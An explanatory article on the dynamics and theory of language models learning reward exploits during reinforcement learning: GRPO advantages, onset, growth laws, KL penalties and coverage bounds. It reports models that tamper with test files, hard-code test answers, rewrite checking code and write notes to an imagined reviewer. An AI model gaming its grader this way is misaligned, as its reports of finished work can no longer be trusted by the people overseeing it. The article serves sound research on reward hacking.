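# Why some reward exploits are learned readily and others resist being learned

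## What it means for a model to learn a reward exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. After the system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The reward nearly always measures something simpler than what the designers want. A *reward exploit* is behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. Many papers call this a *reward hack*, and the flaw that makes it possible is a *loophole*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The boat was supposed to finish the course quickly, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) explains that this extra reward made circling over the same blocks the best strategy.

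Large language models now go through the same kind of training, often with several loopholes available, and they learn to exploit only some of them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, so that a model could cheat by altering either the puzzle or the test. Under reinforcement learning alone, six of the eight learned neither trick. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to cheat on about 60 percent of problems, always by changing the puzzle's target number rather than the test. Why did this model learn to cheat, and why did it use only that loophole?

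### One step of training

The model being trained is called the *policy*, which is a probability distribution over what to write next, given everything written so far. The *starting model* is the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. It has already been pretrained on a large body of text and has often also gone through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs.

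In each training step, the policy writes several complete attempts, or *rollouts*, for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its distribution. A grader, which may be a program that runs tests or another language model, scores every rollout. An update then shifts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in lower-scoring rollouts less likely. For example, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts per step, for 300 steps.

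"Better" needs a point of comparison. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the comparison is with the other rollouts on the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ receives the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the update. If all rollouts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. The original method also includes a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Many recent set-ups for reasoning tasks switch it off, according to the textbook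 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### A coding task with two loopholes

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the *n*th digit of the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10, 11, and so on. The prompt includes two test cases, one where *n* = 3 and the answer is 3, and one where *n* = 11 and the answer is 0. The grader runs a test file containing those two cases, which the model has permission to edit.

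In an honest rollout, the model writes a function that works out which number the *n*th digit belongs to and returns the digit. In a hard-coding rollout, the function returns 3 when the input is 3 and 0 for everything else. In a tampering rollout, the model leaves the function empty and rewrites the test file so that it always reports success. All three earn full marks on the *proxy reward*, the score used in training. Only the honest rollout earns full marks on the *true reward*, the score the designers would give if they could check everything, for instance by running dozens of further cases that the model can't access.

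The digit problem comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which built the two loopholes into separate environments. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling, plus 3 for passing either the full test suite or the weaker check that the loophole exposes. An exploit and a correct solution therefore each earned 3.5.

Researchers define "exploit" differently. Khalifa and colleagues count any rollout that earns the proxy reward without the true one. When tests are sparse, this includes genuine attempts with bugs. Many of the apparent exploits in the training runs of *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the AI research group EleutherAI, were such attempts. Deng and colleagues count a program as hard-coding only when it passes every visible example and none of the hidden tests, so a partly correct algorithm falls into a residual category. They define tampering more broadly,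 counting any rollout with a rigged test even if its solution also works. Comparing exploit rates across papers therefore requires checking how each one defines an exploit.

### Loophole, ability, inclination, habit

The statement "the model can cheat on this task" can mean four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

"Reward exploit" may refer only to a *loophole* in the environment, such as an editable test file, which exists whatever model is being trained.

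Learning an exploit may mean having the *ability* to use it, so that the model would succeed if asked to. This ability varies with the exploit. In EleutherAI's collection of 26 exploit types, the easiest require only a particular string in a comment. One of the harder ones requires code that alters the test inputs before the grader computes the expected answers from them.

*Inclination* is how often the model uses the loophole without being asked to. The starting model's inclination is the exploit's *starting probability*. Khalifa and colleagues came across unprompted cheating by accident while collecting example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. When the model could not find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the checking code, and about 1.2 percent of the examples they kept contained some kind of cheat.

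A *learned habit* is a behaviour that persists after training has made it frequent. When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those examples and then applied reinforcement learning, the model's cheating rate rose from near zero to 96 percent.

EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest example of models with similar ability to exploit but different inclinations to do so. The group trained models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent. Without the request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the time and Qwen under 5 percent, a difference that testing only with the request would have missed. Earlier attempts to teach smaller Qwen 3 models to exploit by reinforcement learning had mostly failed, and EleutherAI suspects this is because Qwen's inclination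 to exploit is slow to change.

A model's ability to exploit a reward can also change during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a learned capability to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the proxy will accept it. The paper treats this capability as a precursor that training on a proxy reward teaches before any exploiting is visible. If this is right, a policy whose behaviour still looks honest may already be better able to exploit the proxy than the starting model was.

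### From loophole to habit

For a model to learn an exploit, the policy has to sample it, the grader has to reward it, the rollout has to score above its group's average, the update has to reinforce the steps responsible, and no competing behaviour can displace it. The usual explanations for why some exploits are never learned apply at different stages of this process.

A policy learns only from the outputs it samples. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from a small model, before any fine-tuning, for 14 known tricks that fool AI judges, and found 19 instances. At 256 rollouts per step, that rate would give roughly one instance every 36 steps across all 14 tricks. According to the starting-probability explanation, exploits differ mainly in how often the starting model tries them. A model that tends to write special cases when stuck will come across hard-coding early in training. If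 it never opens the test file, it won't learn to tamper with the tests.

Not every attempt at an exploit earns reward. A hard-coded function may cover one visible case and miss the other, and a rewritten test file may crash. The share of attempts that the grader rewards is the exploit's *acceptance rate*. For wrong answers, this is the grader's false-positive rate. An exploit's *exposure* is its starting probability times its acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues multiply exposure by the number of rollouts per step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits in that step. For example, an exploit that appears in 4 percent of rollouts and succeeds a tenth of the time yields about one rewarded example in a step of 256 rollouts.

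The advantage a rollout gets from an exploit depends on how the rest of its group scores. Suppose eight rollouts attempt the digit problem. One tampers with the test file and scores 1, while seven make honest attempts that fail and score 0. The tampering rollout gets an advantage of about 2.5, and each failure gets about −0.35. If five of the seven had solved the problem correctly, the tampering rollout's advantage would have been about 0.54. If all seven had, its advantage would have been zero, so the tampering would have been neither rewarded nor penalized, because the grader gives it the same score as an honest success.

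*Reward sparsity* is how rarely a rollout earns a reward that sets it apart from the others. When the policy almost never solves a task, every rollout in most groups scores zero and the policy barely changes. The first rollout to score is then reinforced very strongly, whether it solves the task or exploits the reward. Sparse reward can therefore delay all learning and still favour an exploit once one appears.

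In a tampering rollout, the model may restate the problem, draft half an algorithm, give up and only then overwrite the test file. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which of those steps the reward should strengthen. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the abandoned draft gets as much credit as the overwrite command. Training separates the two only over many rollouts, because drafts also appear in failing attempts, where the update makes them less likely, while the overwrite command keeps appearing in rewarded ones. This separation is harder when an exploit needs several separate actions. Some other methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, from which GRPO descends), train an additional network to estimate a separate advantage for each token.

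Clipping also makes rare behaviour harder to learn. In GRPO, once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, the current batch stops pushing it up. The limit was 28 percent in the runs of Lyu and colleagues, so a token that started at one in a thousand would get no further push from that batch after reaching about 1.3 in a thousand. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such clipping can keep a model from learning rare but important tokens. The book is referring to key reasoning steps, but the same arithmetic applies to the first token of a file edit.

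**Crowding out.** The probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely. *Interference* is the effect that learning one behaviour has on another. Its best-known form in this setting is competition between the exploit and the honest task. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments from an AI company, argues that exploits stay rare while the policy can still improve at the visible task, and become dominant once that task is either mastered or too hard for the policy to learn. Competition can also run the other way. In some of Khalifa and colleagues' models, honest solving declined as cheating spread.

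Exploits also compete with each other. If hard-coding becomes common first, it raises the average score of each group, and tampering then becomes more common only if the grader accepts it at a rate above that average. An exploit with a higher acceptance rate can still overtake one that spread earlier, provided the policy still samples it. Lyu and colleagues saw this happen several times.

### Setting the moment of onset

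Papers usually date the learning of an exploit by its *onset*, the training step at which its frequency passes some threshold. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which half of all rollouts contain the exploit. Lyu and colleagues test the model on separate evaluation problems every ten steps and require the exploit's frequency to be five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations.

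The choice of rule can determine whether an exploit counts as learned. In one experiment, Prime Intellect asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday", which initially appeared in 0.16 percent of stories. When the run ended at step 100, the word appeared in 47.7 percent of stories, and its frequency was still rising. The exploit had no onset under the half-of-rollouts rule, but it had one well before the end of the run under a five-point rule.

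The threshold matters less for exploits that spread quickly. In another of the company's experiments, the word "silver" went from appearing in almost no responses to about half of them in roughly 20 steps, so any threshold in that range gives nearly the same onset step. The choice of definition matters more when growth is slow, the run is short or one exploit takes over from another. In a takeover, it can even change which exploit counts as having come first. Deng and colleagues found that onset also varies by chance across repeated runs of an identical set-up, so they predict a distribution of onsets instead of a single number.

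### Why the known exploits are a biased sample

An exploit becomes known only if a policy learns it, somebody notices, and somebody writes it down. Often nobody writes it down. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including exploits. Sixteen had never been documented before, and, according to the paper, such accounts mostly circulate among researchers as cautionary tales or jokes.

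People are more likely to notice a bizarre exploit, such as a boat going in circles, than a hard-coded return value in the middle of plausible code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from a large training run. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Because of the rollback, a study of the finished model would have been less likely to find that behaviour.

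Repairs to training environments reduce the record further. During a freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production training mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them only after they were fixed. It also admits that human reviewers had approved some environments that its monitors had correctly flagged, and that other flawed environments went undetected.

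The larger gap in such reports is that they list loopholes that some model used but leave out those that were equally available and that no model used, so they cannot show what distinguishes the two groups. Experiments with planted loopholes can show this, because the researchers know which loopholes were available. Even these experiments count only the exploits that their detectors recognise. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 families of exploit, and they note that a larger model might find one outside the list.

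## What theory predicts for a rare exploit

In the simplest case, a grader passes any program that opens with a certain comment, and the starting model writes that comment with probability $p_0$. The reward depends on a single decision, so credit assignment is not a problem. We assume for now that the exploit always earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Before the model exploits the grader most of the time, it has to sample the exploit at least once, and training then has to make the exploit common. Both steps take longer as $p_0$ falls, but for different reasons.

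### The wait for a first sample

If each rollout independently contains the exploit with probability $p_0$, the chance that $N$ rollouts contain no instance of it is

$$(1-p_0)^N.$$

Each run by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 rollouts, so $N = 76{,}800$. For an exploit with a starting probability of one in 100,000, the formula gives about a 46 percent chance that a run never produces it, so two researchers using the same model and loophole could report opposite results by luck alone. That chance drops to about 0.05 percent for a starting probability of one in 10,000 and rises to 93 percent for one in a million. A run needs about $3/p_0$ rollouts for a 95 percent chance of at least one instance.

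If the grader accepts only some attempts, exposure replaces $p_0$ in the formula. These figures are for a fixed $p_0$, but training on other behaviour can raise or lower it before the exploit first appears.

### The growth from rare to common

A language model turns numerical scores, called *logits*, into probabilities with the softmax function: behaviour $a$ with logit $\theta_a$ gets probability $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_b e^{\theta_b}$. Policy-gradient training moves each logit in the direction that raises expected reward. If every behaviour has its own logit, the slope of expected reward with respect to $\theta_a$, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write it, is

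$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for $a$ and $\bar r$ is the policy's mean reward. The bracket is the advantage. The factor $\pi(a)$ in front of it is what holds back a rare exploit, because even a very large advantage moves the logit only slightly when the behaviour hardly ever occurs.

With two behaviours, the exploit at probability $p$ and everything else at $1-p$, the mean reward is $p$. At learning rate $\eta$ the exploit's logit rises at $\eta p(1-p)$ and the other logit falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at $2\eta p(1-p)$. Each unit of gap changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

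$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2,$$

and integrating from $p_0$ to one half gives the wait

$$T = \frac{1}{2\eta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For small $p_0$ the first term dominates, so the wait scales as $1/p_0$. An exploit that starts at 1 percent of rollouts takes about $54/\eta$ units of time to reach half of them, and one that starts at 0.01 percent takes about $5{,}009/\eta$. The second exploit stays below 1 percent for almost 99 percent of its wait. Someone reading 100 rollouts at a time would probably see an honest model for most of training and then a sudden change, even though the same equation governs the whole run.

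*Natural gradient* methods measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters, and this removes the factor $\pi(a)$. Each step then multiplies a behaviour's probability by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and rescales the total to one. The exploit's odds grow exponentially from the start:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p), \qquad T = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

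Under this second law, the wait is $4.6/\eta$ when the exploit starts at 1 percent and $9.2/\eta$ when it starts at 0.01 percent, so making the exploit a hundred times rarer only doubles the wait. Theorists often use this law because its solution is simpler. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses it too, but warns that it is an idealization and that standard policy-gradient updates do not follow it.

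GRPO lies between the two because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the average push on a prompt with success rate $p$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group gets large, compared with $p(1-p)$ without the division. With this push, the wait in the two-behaviour model scales as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

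| Update rule | Growth law | Wait from 1% to 50% | Wait from 0.01% to 50% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | $2\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$ | $54/\eta$ | $5{,}009/\eta$ | 93 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ | $9.8/\eta$ | $100/\eta$ | 10 |
| Natural gradient | $\eta\,p(1-p)$ | $4.6/\eta$ | $9.2/\eta$ | 2 |

Only the ratios are comparable between rows, since a unit of learning rate means something different under each rule.

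The middle row overstates how much GRPO helps with a rare exploit. It is based on groups that each contain many instances of the exploit, which would require tens of thousands of rollouts per group if the exploit appears in 0.01 percent of rollouts. In a group of eight, the exploit usually doesn't appear, and when it does, it appears once. The average push is then about $\sqrt{7}\,p$, which is 2.6 times the ordinary gradient's but still proportional to $p$. For exploits much rarer than one per group, GRPO shortens the wait by a constant factor, but the wait still scales as $1/p_0$.

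### Theorems on plateaus and low reward variance

The slow growth is not an artefact of the two-behaviour model. Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, proved that for any learning rate up to 1 some starting policy stays near a worse behaviour for at least

$$\frac{C}{\Delta \cdot \pi_0(a^*)}$$

updates, where $\pi_0(a^*)$ is the starting probability of the best behaviour, $\Delta$ is its reward advantage over the runner-up and $C$ is a constant. In their simulations the escape time grew in proportion to $1/\pi_0(a^*)$. The proof assumes exact gradients, so the policy is stuck even though the training algorithm knows the reward for every behaviour. Larger learning rates and normalized gradients did not work well as remedies, even on these simple problems.

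Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the number of updates training needs can grow faster than exponentially with how far ahead the rewards lie, even with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and at most three actions per state. Their construction relies on a long chain of decisions, which compounds the delays. For a single decision among $K$ options, also from a uniform start, Mei and colleagues' convergence paper bounds the remaining shortfall in reward after $t$ updates by $5K^2/t$. A one-decision exploit may still be slow to learn because it is rare, but it doesn't face those compounding delays.

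The variance of the reward leads to a similar conclusion. When a share $p$ of rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the reward's standard deviation (STD) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when $p$ is small. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $\text{STD}^{2/3}$. The bound applies to real language-model architectures, and a version of it covers PPO. In a simplified linear model, they also showed that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order $1/\text{STD}^2$, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs only order $\ln(1/\text{STD})$. For a rare exploit, $\text{STD}^2$ is almost exactly $p_0$, so the bound for reinforcement learning matches the $1/p_0$ law.

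Their experiments used small classifiers pretrained to give almost no probability, on some inputs, to the label that would later earn reward. They then trained with exact gradients, so slow sampling could not explain slow growth. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning reached it quickly. The Adam optimizer did not help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute almost nothing.

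A small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning greatly raised the final reward. On one question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, and adding supervised fine-tuning first raised this to 0.54. With 1 percent of the labelled inputs and 40 percent of the usual fine-tuning steps, the final reward was still 96 percent of that reached after full fine-tuning. Those examples taught the intended task, but the mathematics is the same for an exploit, so a few demonstrations of a cheat should also shorten the time reinforcement learning takes to learn it.

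Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used the bound on gradients to derive a bound on time. They showed that for general language-model policies, raising the reward by a fixed amount takes time of at least order $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}$ is the average reward variance at the start. This dependence is weaker than $1/p_0$, as expected for a result that covers so many architectures. For policies with a separate logit for each output, they also showed that time of order $1/p_0$ is enough when one output's reward is far enough above the others. In experiments with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, the starting reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one epoch.

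These variance results describe how fast a policy learns in general, not how fast it learns an exploit. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the variance is high and the policy learns quickly, but it may be learning to solve the problems rather than to exploit the reward.

### Beating the average

Real policies have more than two behaviours, and the others also earn reward. Under the natural gradient, the exploit's probability changes as

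$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p\,(r_{\text{exploit}} - \bar r),$$

so the exploit grows only while its expected reward exceeds the policy's mean reward. An exploit that the grader accepts 30 percent of the time will spread through a policy that solves 10 percent of its problems and die out in one that solves half of them. The mean also rises during training, so an exploit can grow early on and shrink later without any change to the loophole.

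Group normalization changes the size of this effect but not its direction. If a share $q$ of a group earns reward, *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) gives the advantages as

$$A_{\text{rewarded}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{unrewarded}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

At $q = 0.2$ a rewarded rollout gets about 2.0 and an unrewarded one −0.5. At $q = 0.65$ the values are 0.73 and −1.36. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gives slightly smaller numbers, such as the 1.79 that *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) lists for one success in five, where the formula gives 2.) For an exploit with acceptance rate $a$, weighting the two advantages by how often each occurs gives an average of

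$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

An exploit that works half the time has an average normalized advantage of +0.75 on problems where 20 percent of rollouts earn reward, and −0.31 on problems where 65 percent do. Training therefore makes the exploit more common on the harder problems and less common on the easier ones.

Normalization strengthens the push toward a rewarded rollout most when success is rare. In a group of 16, a lone rewarded rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates. Clipping does not cap this advantage. The stronger push is also noisier, because dividing by a small reward spread raises the minimum variance of the gradient estimate, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves. Some implementations, such as the one in *Agon* (2026), drop groups in which every rollout scores the same.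 With groups of eight, an exploit that occurs in 0.01 percent of rollouts appears in fewer than one group in a thousand.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes close to a direct test of competition with honest reward. Its models solved problems legitimately for a time and could then return to hacking. When the experimenters capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner in both models they tried. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct stayed honest throughout, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems, still went back to hacking. The cap changes which rollouts enter the update, not their rewards, so it tests the rule indirectly, but the results are in the direction the rule predicts.

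Under the ordinary gradient, an exploit that earns more than the average reward is guaranteed a rising logit, but its probability can still fall if a competitor's logit rises faster. Mei and colleagues' convergence paper gives an example with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5, 1 and 94 percent, the policy gets close to the best action within 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy moves toward the second-best action, the best action loses probability early on, and the policy needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. If the best action is a flawless exploit and the second-best is honest work that usually passes, a small head start for honest work delays the exploit by thousands of updates. If the roles are reversed, an imperfect exploit delays a better honest solution for just as long.

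*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces the trap to failures, meaning rollouts that score worse than the policy's most common behaviour. As long as the policy still produces some failures, they pull the mean reward below that of the most common behaviour. That behaviour then has a positive advantage, and because it is common, its logit grows at nearly full speed. The paper's modified update gives less weight to failures and more to rare successes, and near such a trap its escape time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. With a flawed grader, the same change would also speed up the learning of rare exploits.

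When an exploit and an honest solution both earn full marks, the ordinary gradient raises the logit of the more common one faster, while the natural gradient leaves their ratio unchanged. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that in an idealized model the accepted solution with the highest starting probability eventually takes all the probability. The total reward doesn't show which solution is gaining. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits the accepted rollouts into correct ones and hacks, and shows that total acceptance and the hacked share can rise together. True performance falls once the loss from the growing hacked share outweighs the gain from higher acceptance.

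### What a KL penalty allows

Now add a KL penalty, so that training maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For an exploit that earns $\Delta r$ more than everything else, the final odds are

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}.$$

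With $p_0$ at one in a million and $\Delta r = 1$, the odds end at about 485 to 1 in favour of the exploit when $\beta = 0.05$, and at about 0.02 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. Doubling the penalty cuts the exploit from nearly every rollout to about 2 percent of them. The odds are even at $\beta = \Delta r / \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$, which is 0.07 here and 0.22 for an exploit that starts at 1 percent. A penalty that suppresses a very rare exploit may therefore do little against a more common one.

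This calculation changes if the starting model also solves the problem honestly 10 percent of the time, for the same reward. The factor $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ then multiplies both probabilities and cancels out of their ratio, so even at $\beta = 0.05$ the one-in-a-million exploit rises to only about one in 100,000. The exploit becomes dominant on prompts where the model has no honest way to earn the reward.

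These values of $\beta$ do not apply to GRPO, which weighs the penalty against normalized advantages instead of raw rewards. By the formulas above, the advantages of a rewarded and an unrewarded rollout differ by $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is at least 2 in a large group. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exploit's odds could grow by a factor of at least $e^{20}$, and the exploit that seemed contained at 0.02 to 1 would end at 485 to 1 or more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses this case and proves that GRPO's success rate settles at a fixed point above the starting model's.

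The formula predicts the policy that training would eventually reach, but not how long it would take. Even if that final policy would almost always use an exploit, the exploit may initially be too rare for the policy to sample before the run stops.

### The starting model has to cover the exploit

Could a better algorithm find the exploit without waiting for luck? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much sampling any algorithm needs. Their *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio, over all prompts and outputs, between an output's probability under the best KL-penalized policy and its probability under the starting model:

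$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best policy nearly always uses the exploit, this is about $1/p_0$. They proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that avoids testing a large share of all possible outputs has to draw a number of samples of at least order

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, provided the model has enough adjustable features. Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce how many outputs the grader has to score, but not how many the model has to generate. For a one-in-a-million exploit under a weak penalty, the bound is on the order of a million samples, and Lyu and colleagues' runs had 76,800.

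The proof uses a single hidden output, with nothing else to guide the model towards it, and a simplified model in which only a final linear layer changes. Real exploits are often close to other behaviours that are rewarded. A model that learns to open the test file for legitimate reasons is already partway to editing it, so $p_0$ for editing the file can rise before the model has ever tampered with it. The theorem is therefore best read as a limit on exploits that no other rewarded behaviour leads to. Evidence from released models suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't often take a model far beyond its starting point. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training and found that, given the same number of attempts, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

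Coverage depends on both the model and the loophole. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for reward functions. A function that quickly improves one starting model can take arbitrarily long to improve another, even when both begin with the same true reward, because the second gives almost no probability to the outputs that the function singles out. Differences like those between Khalifa and colleagues' eight models are therefore to be expected, even if all eight could carry out the cheat on request.

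### Where the simple model breaks down

A language model can write the same exploit in many ways, all of which share parameters with each other and with honest code, so the exploit has no separate logit. An update on one prompt changes behaviour on thousands of others. This can speed up learning of an exploit, when success on one prompt makes it more likely everywhere, or slow it down, when training on honest solutions makes the exploit rarer. Mei and Osband found an exact counterexample in which their escape guarantee fails because parameters are shared. In an image-classification test with a shared network, however, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

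*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a case in which training on sparse reward did not favour the right behaviour. Fewer than 2 percent of rollouts succeeded on its harder program-writing tasks. Over more than a thousand GRPO steps, the log-probability of incorrect programs rose about three times as much as that of correct ones, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed near 21 percent. This can't happen in the two-behaviour model, where raising one probability lowers the other, but training a network can make everything it already tends to write more likely.

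Two exploits with the same measured starting probability can have very different onsets, depending on how that probability is spread across prompts. Suppose an exploit appears in 1 percent of rollouts overall. If it has a 1 percent chance on every prompt, it grows slowly at first under the ordinary gradient. If it has a 10 percent chance on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest, its overall frequency initially grows about ten times as fast, because growth on each prompt depends on the square of the exploit's probability there.

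It is also unclear which growth law applies to a large model. Razin and colleagues note that a true natural gradient is impractical because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. But PPO was derived from natural-gradient methods, as Li and colleagues note, and Adam applies its own rescaling to updates. The kind of exploit also matters. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), onset depended partly on how closely a judge's bias was entangled with the task, which a model with one logit per behaviour cannot represent.

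### Predictions that experiments can test

The clearest test is to change an exploit's starting probability, $p_0$, a hundredfold and hold everything else fixed. The number of steps before onset should change by a factor of nearly 100 under the ordinary gradient or GRPO with small groups, but only by a factor of about 2 under the natural gradient. A change of nearly 100 could also come from the wait for a first sample of the exploit, since the average wait scales as $1/p_0$ too. Adding more prompts to each step separates the two explanations, because it shortens the wait proportionally but leaves the average growth rate unchanged.

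A second test compares two exploits that each yield one rewarded instance per thousand rollouts. One appears in 1 percent of rollouts and works a tenth of the time, and the other appears in 0.1 percent and always works. If nothing else earns reward, the ordinary gradient predicts nearly equal waits, of $541/\eta$ and $506/\eta$. The natural gradient predicts $46/\eta$ and $6.9/\eta$, so the reliable exploit should be learned much sooner. It should also be learned first under either rule once honest work succeeds more than a tenth of the time, because the unreliable exploit then earns less than the average reward.

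A third test is to vary problem difficulty. Making problems easier should slow the growth of any exploit. Once problems are easy enough, an unreliable exploit should start to decline, while one that always works should level off once all other attempts succeed too.

Comparisons between whole training recipes are weaker tests of the theory. Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hacking rate does not always lead to an earlier onset, and that the same starting policy can have very different onsets when the curriculum, the number of rollouts or the learning rate changes. These findings are consistent with the theory, because its equations include all three factors as well as $p_0$. The theory would be harder to defend if, within a single recipe, the rarer of two equally reliable exploits were consistently learned first.

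## What theory predicts for exploits that take many steps

Writing a magic comment takes one decision, but rewriting a test file takes several. The model has to find the file, open it, change the right lines, save it and submit code that the altered test accepts. If it gets one step wrong, the exploit usually earns no reward. The policy therefore has to sample the whole chain before any part of it is rewarded, and training then has to strengthen the steps that mattered.

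### The combination lock

Theorists study this problem with the *combination lock*, an artificial task in which an agent must choose correctly at every step and earns a reward only at the end. With 20 steps and two choices at each, random guessing opens the lock about once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts. Lyu and colleagues used 256 rollouts per training step. At that rate, opening the lock would take 4,096 training steps on average, and their runs lasted 300. A lock with 40 steps would take about a trillion attempts.

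Now suppose that every correct choice earns a reward immediately. A learner that repeats the rewarded choices and guesses the next one fails, on average, once per step before guessing right. It opens the 20-step lock after about 20 failures and the 40-step lock after about 40. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the difference to adaptation, since a learner that cannot adjust its exploration to what it has already found must guess all the steps at once.

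Knowing the exact gradient does not remove the problem. Let $x$ be the probability of the correct choice at each of $H$ steps. If every step has its own pair of logits, the ordinary gradient gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2\eta\,x^{H+1}(1-x)^2,$$

which for $H = 1$ is the growth law for a one-step exploit. With 20 steps and $x$ starting at one half, the policy needs about $118{,}000/\eta$ units of time before it opens the lock in half of its attempts. A one-step exploit that starts at one in $2^{20}$ needs about $524{,}000/\eta$. The chain is faster because each success strengthens 20 choices instead of one. In this model, then, a long exploit is hard to learn because the complete sequence is rare, and its length adds no further penalty.

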